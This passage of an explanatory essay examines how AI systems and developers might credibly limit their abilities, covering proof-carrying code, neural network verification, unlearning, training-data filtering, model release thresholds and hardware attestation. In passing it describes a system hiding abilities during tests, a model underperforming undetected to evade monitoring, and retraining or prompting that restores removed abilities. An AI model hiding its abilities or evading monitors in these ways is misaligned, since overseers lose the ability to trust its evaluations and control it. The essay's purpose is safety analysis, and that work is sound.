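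Patell and Guest discuss a scheme in which the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then before attacking. Patell and Guest still see some use in a delay that lasts well beyond the arrival of powerful AI, because rivals could use the time to negotiate or catch up.

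The agent and its partner might instead agree that the ability can be restored only if both consent, perhaps by each holding half of a digital key. The agent could then still use the ability in emergencies when its partner also wanted it to act. If the ability is worth 4 and half of that value comes from such emergencies, the agent again loses 2 by accepting the limit.

A key split between the agent and its partner protects only the people who hold part of it. The two could agree to restore the ability the agent gave up and use it against somebody else, much as Schelling's house seller could pay a third party to release the buyer from his bet. An agent that had grown strong might also take its partner's half by force.

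Patell and Guest have the same worry about assets held by a third party. They suggest, among other things, keeping American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The United States could still attack, but to keep its chips it would have to overcome the host and the victim at the same time.

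### The agent's choice and the developer's

The arguments so far are about an agent that decides for itself whether to accept a lasting limit. Today a developer usually decides what its system can do, which changes each argument.

| Argument | If the AI system chooses | If the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The limit wins deals and access | The system must want what they bring | The developer gains customers or permission to operate |
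| The limit prevents an attack | The system avoids shutdown | The developer or its government avoids action by rivals |
| The lost option may matter later | The system gives up some of its future plans | The developer loses customers who want the ability |
| A fake is cheaper | The system hides the ability during tests | The developer shows inspectors one model and runs another |
| Most goals favour keeping options open | The theorems concern this choice | The theorems don't describe a developer's decision |

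Bostrom writes about the system's own choice whether to accept a limit, while Patell and Guest write about a government, which could restrict its AI systems whether or not they agreed.

A developer may also want limits for reasons other than winning an outsider's trust. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, note that when a team of AI agents learns only to do a task well, power can become so concentrated that one faulty or hostile member ruins the result for everyone. They propose explicitly discouraging this concentration. The designer makes that decision for the whole team, so it is little evidence of whether any member would have accepted the limit voluntarily.

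A developer that can impose a limit can often remove it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. Even a partner that is satisfied about the system therefore has to ask what the system's owner would gain by restoring the ability. The calculation is the same, except that L is now the ability's value to the owner.

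## What can be proved about a program or a neural network

An agent that can easily fake a limit has little reason to adopt a real one. A mathematical proof would be very hard to fake, because a false statement has no valid proof. How much proofs help a partner depends on which statements about an AI system anyone can prove.

### Why no checker works for every program

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever write a file outside a folder called "work". If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker predicts that the program will never write outside the folder, the program does so. If the checker predicts that it will, the program stops without writing anything. The checker is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

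Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a procedure could check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

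The theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving things about a particular program, and an agent that wants trust can choose a program that makes this easy. Compare two programs:

- One program saves files only through a short routine. The routine deletes everything from the requested file name except letters and digits, puts "work/" in front of what is left, and writes the file. Whatever name the rest of the program requests, the file ends up in the folder.
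- Another program goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it writes a file outside the folder. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can yet prove that this program obeys the rule.

A partner can refuse every program that comes without a proof. It will reject some harmless programs, probably including the one that searches for the number, but it won't accept a harmful one. The proof-based programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma do the same when they defect against code that is too complex to analyse. The agent is then responsible for making its code simple enough.

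### Code that carries its own proof

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, turned this idea into a method for operating systems. The kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the computer, can use it to run code from a supplier it has no reason to trust. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, presents it as a general technique for any computer that receives programs from strangers. For the folder rule, it would work like this:

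1. The recipient publishes the rule that every write must go to a file inside "work".
2. The supplier sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The recipient's software finds every instruction in the program that writes a file and lists what must be true at that point. Here, the file name must start with "work/" and continue with only letters and digits.
4. A small checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by the rules of logic, and that the proof covers everything on the list.
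5. If the proof passes, the recipient runs the program. Otherwise it rejects it.

Because the list comes from the code that arrived, the supplier can't get a harmful program accepted by attaching a proof about a different one. Tampering with the code in transit either invalidates the proof or produces another program that obeys the rule. The recipient doesn't have to consult an outside authority.

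Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually quick. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in their ability to write formal proofs. They still make mistakes, but the checker rejects an incorrect proof. An agent could therefore write the proof about its own code, and its partner would have to trust the checker but not the agent. Some checkers have had bugs that let false proofs through, so a careful partner might use several checkers written by different people.

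A proof also covers only what the rule mentions. The program that saves files through one routine might still use another program to write outside the folder, unless the rule forbids that too.

### A plan to control AI with proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose basing AI safety on proofs. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most tasks, and assume that some of it will be hostile or controlled by hostile people. They argue that no AGI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

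Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful chips run only code that carries a proof of compliance with agreed rules. "Provable contracts" would control drones, DNA synthesis machines and other dangerous devices, with secure hardware checking each action against a formal rule before the device carries it out. Breaking a provable contract would be physically impossible, so compliance wouldn't depend on fear of the courts, as it partly does with ordinary contracts. They think networks of these contracts might eliminate prisoner's dilemmas.

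Humans would decide on the rules, with help from AI. AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the checker. Checkers can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for Metamath, a system that can express nearly all of mathematics.

Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then convert these into ordinary code, because they consider the networks' inner workings too messy for proofs. An AI could write the code directly or extract the algorithm from a trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance, because they think the great advantage of networks is in learning, and that ordinary code can run what a network has learned just as well. But they acknowledge that a system may need to be an AGI before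 it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late.

Their argument that nothing else will work relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation that fits the assumptions violates it, and a powerful adversary may find that situation. But engineers who fail to find a proof haven't shown that none exists. Even if none exists, the violation may be in a situation that the assumptions allow but that could never occur in reality. A missing proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a system is dangerous.

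### Objections and replies

Someone first has to state the rule mathematically. This is easy for the rule about the folder but much harder for a rule against spreading misinformation. As *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out, even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

If the rule concerns the physical world, the proof also needs a model of the world. The essay argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Advances in AI have so far helped much more with finding proofs than with building such models or collecting the data. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens the biology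 that some of these proposals require to a thousand years of progress. It supports using AI to write verified software, but considers building only that, instead of generally capable AI, uncompetitive.

A proof about a program can leave out much of what could go wrong. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the lander's own code, but they didn't prove that it would land. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around 20% of the risk to software.

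Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate some of these problems. Their open research questions include how to limit the error when a formal model approximates a physical device. They would also start with rules that are easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Omohundro has since replied to critics that engineers can design new systems with proofs in mind rather than verify every existing one. He thinks coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that the first ones could be digital versions of rules people already follow in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A comment on the critical essay similarly argues that proving a DNA synthesis machine can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body.

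These replies defend a much weaker guarantee than safety from AGI. A machine that won't make known pathogens might still make a new one. But a weaker guarantee may be enough to earn a partner's trust. The bank in the first section needed to know that the AI system had no means of moving money out of customers' accounts, which is a much simpler question than whether it could do any harm.

### What tools can prove about neural networks

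Today's leading AI systems are built around large neural networks, but researchers can so far prove things only about much smaller ones. A typical question is whether an image classifier will keep giving an image the same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. There are too many altered images to test, so verification tools calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, this proves that the label will stay the same.

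The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The output is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two neurons' ranges calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and analyzing each half separately halves the error, and further splitting reduces it more. In a deep network the errors accumulate, and the number of splits needed can grow exponentially.

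Better tools track some of the connections between neurons, but no known method is fast for every network. An annual competition for these tools includes networks that encode an NP-complete logic problem, so a tool that was fast on all networks would solve that problem quickly.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool in 2026 settled about 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving that 1,982 properties hold and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months using an AI coding assistant.

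These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A simulated drone is stable within a certain region |
| Text filters | 4,000 | A sentence gets the same classification after rewording |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | The advice meets a condition for a whole range of flight situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
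| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all of the pixels doesn't change the label |

The number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some questions about the large classifier, for example, allow changes to only one of its 150,528 input values. A network's inclusion in the competition also doesn't mean that the tools answered the hard questions about it.

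The vision transformers are closest in design to language models, which are usually transformers too. Their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component. A language model with 76 billion parameters would be a million times larger than the bigger of the two. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) takes a theoretical approach to verifying language models, relating types of transformer to simpler machines that mathematicians understand well. This can show what a type of model can compute, but a partner usually needs to know what a particular trained model will do.

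Even the proofs about text filters leave out the language model that turns each sentence into the list of numbers the filter classifies. They cover every list within a box drawn around the lists for the rewordings that the researchers generated, but not a new rewording whose list falls outside the box.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, much as a programmer can write clear code, but this tends to make the network less accurate. One image classifier trained this way labelled 57% of test images correctly, on a task where ordinary networks get well over 90%. For only 35% of the images, a verification tool could prove that the classifier would still give the correct label after small changes to the image.

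The partner also has to trust the verification tool. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the competition's fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though only one from the winner. Many tools also ignore the rounding that happens when a computer runs a network. The competition doesn't yet require a proof that a small checker could confirm, as proof-carrying code does, but Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

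### Three claims about what a system cannot do

When people call an AI system provably safe, they may mean very different things. The bank's system illustrates three of them.

| Claim | For the bank's system | Have people proved such claims? |
|---|---|---|
| This code cannot call that function | The program that carries out the system's requests never calls the transfer function | Yes, for real systems |
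| This network will not give that output on these inputs | The network doesn't request a transfer for any input within a certain range | Yes, for small networks and limited ranges |
| This system cannot bring about that result in the world | The system never causes money to leave the accounts | No, only for simplified models of the world |

With enormous effort, engineers have proved that even software as complicated as the operating-system kernel seL4 behaves as specified. Such proofs are useful even when the agent is a large neural network, because a language model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into actions. If this program has no way to call the transfer function, nothing the model writes can make it do so, and the bank doesn't have to understand the model. The bank does need to know that this program is the one running, which is a separate problem that hardware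 can help solve.

The system might still persuade an employee to make the transfer. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover the employee as well as the code. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, no engineered system in use has come with such a proof about its effects in the physical world. The proofs about drone controllers come closer, because they cover how the drone moves over time. But they represent the drone with another small neural network, trained to imitate how a real drone flies. If the imitation is inaccurate, the real drone may behave differently.

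A proof about code can be enough for a partner that thinks the agent probably has no other way to exploit it. Suppose the bank is certain that the system can't call the transfer function, but thinks there is a 25% chance that the system could get the money out some other way. With the trust game's payoffs, the bank would rely on the system if being exploited left the bank with 0, but not if it left the bank with −9.

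### Commitments between systems that cannot read each other

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers how AI systems with different goals could make credible commitments to each other with no authority above them. Leskelä questions the common earlier assumption that such systems would simply read each other's code, because systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as human brains and may differ from each other far more than people do. Early AI systems might therefore be bad at making commitments even if they surpass humans in other ways. Later ones might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because this would help them make deals. A partner would still have to make sure that the system hadn't secretly arranged something in its surroundings before the redesign.

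Systems that can't read each other might jointly build an arbitrator, a much more capable system that examines each of them and reports whether it intends to keep its commitments. None of the parties could easily bias the result, because the others would be watching the construction. But building the arbitrator would take a lot of resources, possibly more than the deals are worth. Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, A and C can make a deal through B.

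An agent might instead send a delegate with different goals to negotiate. Observers could watch the delegate's training, but they would still have to verify that it will act as promised. Simple automatic devices are easier to understand, but they can't express complicated agreements. A clever agent may also be able to keep them from ever triggering.

Most of these methods need the other side's cooperation, which Leskelä thinks makes promises easier to verify than threats. A partner that wants a deal has a reason to inspect the agent, while the target of a threat can refuse to. This partly answers the worry that whatever makes promises credible makes threats credible too. The argument doesn't apply to simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats well because the target can easily understand them.

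Whether a network's commitments can be verified depends largely on whether it is easier to examine the network or to disguise its intentions. Leskelä leaves this question open but doubts that a partner could reliably examine an agent much more capable than itself. Biologists still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, despite having a map of how they connect. But that map doesn't show how strong the connections are, whereas someone with a neural network's weights knows the strength of every connection. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise stress that interpretability researchers can observe every neuron and connection, which brain scientists can't. One reader of Leskelä's analysis thought that an advanced AI could probably verify another large network's commitments, perhaps without knowing much about how it was trained.

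But hidden behaviour can in principle escape inspection, even when the inspector has all the weights. Neither side of this disagreement has shown whether hiding behaviour or detecting it will be easier for advanced systems, and the answer may depend on how capable the examiner is compared with the agent. For some limits, an agent can avoid the need to inspect the network by putting the limit in simple code outside it, where a proof holds whatever the network outputs.

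## Experiments on removing abilities from trained models

No tool can yet prove that a large language model lacks an ability, so a partner has to rely on experiments. The partner also has to know what the developer means by saying a model "can't" do something. A model that never explains how to make a dangerous virus may still be able to use the necessary information, may have lost access to it, or may never have learned it.

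### Refusal, suppression and absence

A language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it further to shape its behaviour, and this later training teaches it to refuse some requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes evidence that the later training leaves facts stored in largely the same places inside the model but substantially changes the internal patterns linked to refusal. Someone who gets past the refusal, through clever wording or a little retraining, will therefore find the knowledge still there. A model's refusal may be a reason to trust it, but is not evidence that it lacks the ability to do what was asked.

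Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular piece of knowledge or ability from an existing model. It usually results in suppression, meaning that the model gives wrong or useless answers even to someone who has got past any refusal. An ability is absent if the model never acquired it, for example because the developer kept the relevant material out of its training data. Both suppression and absence are relevant to a claim that a model can't do something, because in both cases the model fails even when it isn't holding back.

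To test whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it, researchers retrain the model on the missing material and measure how fast the ability returns. They compare it with a model that never had the ability and has to learn it from scratch. If the first model learns much faster, it must have kept some of what it learned before.

### Unlearning and its reversal

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained small models from scratch so the researchers would know what each one had learned. One model had 100 million parameters and learned from two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half in English and half in Korean. They wanted to remove its Korean and keep its English. For comparison, they trained a second model on the English half alone. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, they wanted to remove multiplication and division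 but keep addition and subtraction.

They tried three methods of unlearning:

- **Gradient difference** trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material and well on everything else.
- **Entropy maximization** trains it to treat every possible next token as equally likely when it meets unwanted material.
- **Representation misdirection** pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction on unwanted material and holds it steady elsewhere.

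Before any retraining, entropy maximization cut arithmetic accuracy to 1.3% on multiplication and division but left it at 80% on addition and subtraction. Representation misdirection did worse on both counts, with 6.8% and 62%. But a few steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights, began to restore the lost abilities. Two other methods, designed to resist retraining, also deteriorated significantly by the time Lee and colleagues had retrained the models for 500 steps.

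Better unlearning of the same kind would probably not help. Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they then retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model improved much faster than the English-only model. A partner that only questioned the two models before retraining could hardly have detected this difference.

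More recent work has not settled the problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in its initial training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* describes current methods for removing hazardous knowledge as sometimes shallow or reversible. Researchers keep proposing more robust methods, including those in *RepSelect* (2026) and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

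### Leaving the material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model resists retraining better if its original training data leaves out biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics, as a substitute for dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filters on the training data. They had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect. The strict filter removed every suspect document, which was about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the smaller, more specialised set used in the final stage. A looser filter used a small classifier in the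 final stage to keep suspect documents classified as harmless, and removed only about 5% of that set. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, which makes it hard to use the test to show that knowledge is missing. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably lower the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, though O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much data may have effects that standard tests miss.

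The retraining test used 305 million tokens of text on the unwanted biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after the initial training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. It failed quickly even when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text that was not selected for biology. Retraining on the same text did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

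Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models had never learned the facts, but they could read them in the abstract and answer well. Circuit breaking remained effective in this test because it interferes with how the model processes the subject, wherever the facts come from.

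| What the tester does | Circuit breaking | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains on Wikipedia text | Fails quickly | Holds |
| Retrains on the unwanted biology | Fails much sooner than filtering | Resists for 10,000 steps |
| Supplies the information in the prompt | Holds | Fails |
| Retrains and supplies the information | Fails | Fails |

Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone, but they too failed when the tester combined retraining with information in the prompt.

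A partner therefore has to ask what the model will be connected to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model may use tools such as online search to recover what its developer filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that when the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up directly, so the model adds little. This seems right for single facts, but less so for a task that requires finding, understanding and combining hundreds of them. O'Brien and colleagues also think the weakness could be useful, because a developer that keeps control of its model could give only trusted users a version with access to a database of the missing knowledge. This would lift the limit for those users without changing the model.

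Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for every kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining any better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works better when a behaviour depends on precise information. Scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive, or willing to help with a crime, without any specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

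Teaching the model falsehoods didn't work either. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology texts with errors and added the rewritten texts to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores.

The remaining practical difficulty is deciding what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that catches 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it discards is harmless. The paper discusses an alternative, gradient routing, which steers what the model learns from harmful examples into chosen weights that the developer can later remove. Some unlabelled harmful examples also end up affecting those weights, and one version worked even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*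 instead filters individual tokens, since harmless documents often contain a few unwanted passages.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer with a finished model may not want to start again with filtered data. Lee and colleagues found a way to use the finished model as the teacher in distillation, which trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If the teacher has first unlearned Korean, its weights still contain some of the language, but its outputs show almost none. A student that starts from random weights and sees only those outputs has very little Korean to copy.

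Lee and colleagues retrained such students on Korean and on multiplication and division. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as models that had never been trained on the material. Distillation helped least where the unlearning had worked poorly, as with representation misdirection in arithmetic.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the teacher and repairing it. They replaced each weight w of the unlearned model with (1 − α)w + αβN, where N is random noise, β sets the noise's strength and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0.6, 40% of each old weight survives. They then trained the damaged copy on the undamaged teacher's outputs until it worked again. A higher α made the removal more durable but increased the computation needed for the repair.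 At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It took 60% to 80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

The method worked less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Google's two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. This slowed relearning in both fields, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between what the model lost and what it kept. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did.

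These experiments are also less demanding tests than those on filtering. Retraining of the small models stopped at 500 steps, and Lee and colleagues measured hidden ability by retraining, not by supplying the missing information in the prompt. A distilled model keeps its general skills, so it could presumably use such information as well as a filtered model can.

### What a failed search for an ability shows

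When testers fail to restore an ability, they have shown that restoring it takes more resources than they used, at least by the methods they tried. O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks like theirs show only the minimum of how badly a model could behave, and that a different attack might draw out worse behavior.

The minimum effort needed to restore a removed ability can be quite low. Their 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP questions and the accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and material on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. That expense can deter a hobbyist but not a government.

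How much a failed search should reassure a partner depends on how often the search would find a surviving ability. Suppose the partner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the ability is gone, and that the tests would uncover a surviving ability 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the ability is gone rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or five sixths. That is just enough for the partner to rely on the agent in the version of the trust game where exploitation leaves the partner with −9. If the tests would uncover a surviving ability only half the time, the chance rises to two thirds, which is enough in the original game but not in the riskier one.

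Nobody knows the true detection rate, because testers can't count the abilities that everyone has missed. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Retraining is the most informative of these tests, but it requires access to the model's weights. A partner without that access has to trust the developer to run the test and report the result honestly, or find an outside tester that both sides accept.

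### Releasing a model because it lacks an ability

Developers have used inability as a reason to release their models. The argument usually goes like this:

1. A certain kind of catastrophe would require a model with at least a certain level of ability.
2. Testers tried hard to get that level of ability out of this model and failed.
3. The model therefore adds little to that risk, and the developer can release it without special protections against it.

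The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's goals or on who uses the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that resistance to many kinds of tampering would strengthen the second step, because it would suggest that the ability isn't hidden in the model. But the conclusion covers only the abilities that someone thought to test.

By 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could no longer rule out that one of them would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain weapons of mass destruction. O'Brien and colleagues recount that it released that model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter protections for this reason. By September 2026, its position depended on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones.

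Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for new ones. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards around the model for known weapons, but still relies partly on the model's inability to help with new ones. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from its earlier model Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

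This claim is fairly specific and better than a low test score alone would support, but the margin may be small. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 had called the same judgment much less clear than for previous models. It also acknowledged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An outside review from MCNAIR notes that the finding on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human work, which are hard for others to repeat.

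The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The later wording sets the threshold at a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. A partner told that a model is "below the threshold" still needs to know which wording the developer used, because a model that can't replace the world's best specialists could still be very useful to a competent team.

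Anthropic makes a similar argument about its models acting against people's wishes. Its first claim on this topic in the *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report's listed limitations include that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

### How OpenAI's argument about cyberattacks ended

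OpenAI's safety policy sets a threshold called Critical for cyberattack abilities. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of any severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached the level below, called High.

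On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy also required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

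Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running the browser. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

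OpenAI released Astra on 3 September anyway, but no longer claimed that the model couldn't carry out such attacks. It justified the release by citing training that made Astra more likely to refuse, software that watches for misuse and can stop the model, and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In tests that tried to get round the refusals, Astra turned down 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer of protection, which wouldn't matter if OpenAI could still claim that Astra was unable to carry out the attacks.

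### Why rising ability removes the argument

A developer has to give up the argument before a model reaches the threshold, because the argument needs good evidence that the model falls short. OpenAI could no longer make the argument on 7 August, when its results were still preliminary. Tests also become less useful as models improve. A model that fails half of a test may lack an ability, but a perfect score doesn't show where a model's limits are. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had become too capable for its tests of autonomous work, so the company was relying on impressions.

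According to thezvi, Anthropic tried to hold back Claude Opus 5's cyber ability while improving its other abilities, so it avoided training the model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 could not string many attacks together as Claude Mythos 5 could, but at dangerous tasks it was still much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and closer to Mythos 5. Thezvi predicted that the approach would not work for long.

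Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Opus 5 launched with fairly relaxed restrictions because Anthropic found it less able to exploit security flaws. Two months later, Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 comparable to Mythos 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity, and released it with the same protections as its top models.

This is probably because the abilities are closely connected. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to exploit it. Filtering works best for knowledge found in a small share of documents, which is true of some facts about viruses but much less true of programming. As models get better at using what they read, supplying missing facts in the prompt may also become a more effective way around the limits filtering creates.

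A system with more than one model can still rely on inability by sending some requests to a less capable model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. But Opus 5.5 keeps its own abilities, so the limit is only as reliable as the software that decides which model receives the request.

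## Limits enforced by hardware and surroundings: the record of working systems

A limit outside the model can hold no matter how capable the model becomes, but the partner has to know that the program it inspected is the one running. The machine may belong to the agent's developer, who could replace the program after the inspection.

A trusted execution environment can provide this evidence. It is a protected area of a processor that runs code shielded from the machine's owner. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a cloud company can run such a chip while the manufacturer secures it and the customer keeps control of the data.

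### How attestation works

Attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which code is running on it. A typical check goes like this:

1. As a program loads into the protected area, the processor computes its fingerprint, a number of fixed length. Changing one character of the program changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same one.
2. The program generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the protected area, and the public key goes into the statement.
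3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the public key with a secret key that the manufacturer put into the chip. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls this key the anchor of the whole chain, because software can neither read nor change it.
4. The partner checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer.
5. The partner, or an expert it trusts, reads the published source code, builds the program from it and computes the fingerprint again. If the two match, the program in the protected area is the one they read.
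6. The partner encrypts its messages with the public key, so that only this program can read them.

The partner now knows which code is running, but not what it will do. If the program is short, reading it may be enough to find out, or the supplier could attach a proof about its behavior, as in proof-carrying code. For a neural network, a matching fingerprint shows only that the developer is running the same weights that testers examined. This prevents the developer from showing testers one model and running another, but the model may still have abilities the testers missed.

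The partner also learns nothing about what exists outside the protected area. The developer may be running a second copy without the limit, or the agent may have another account.

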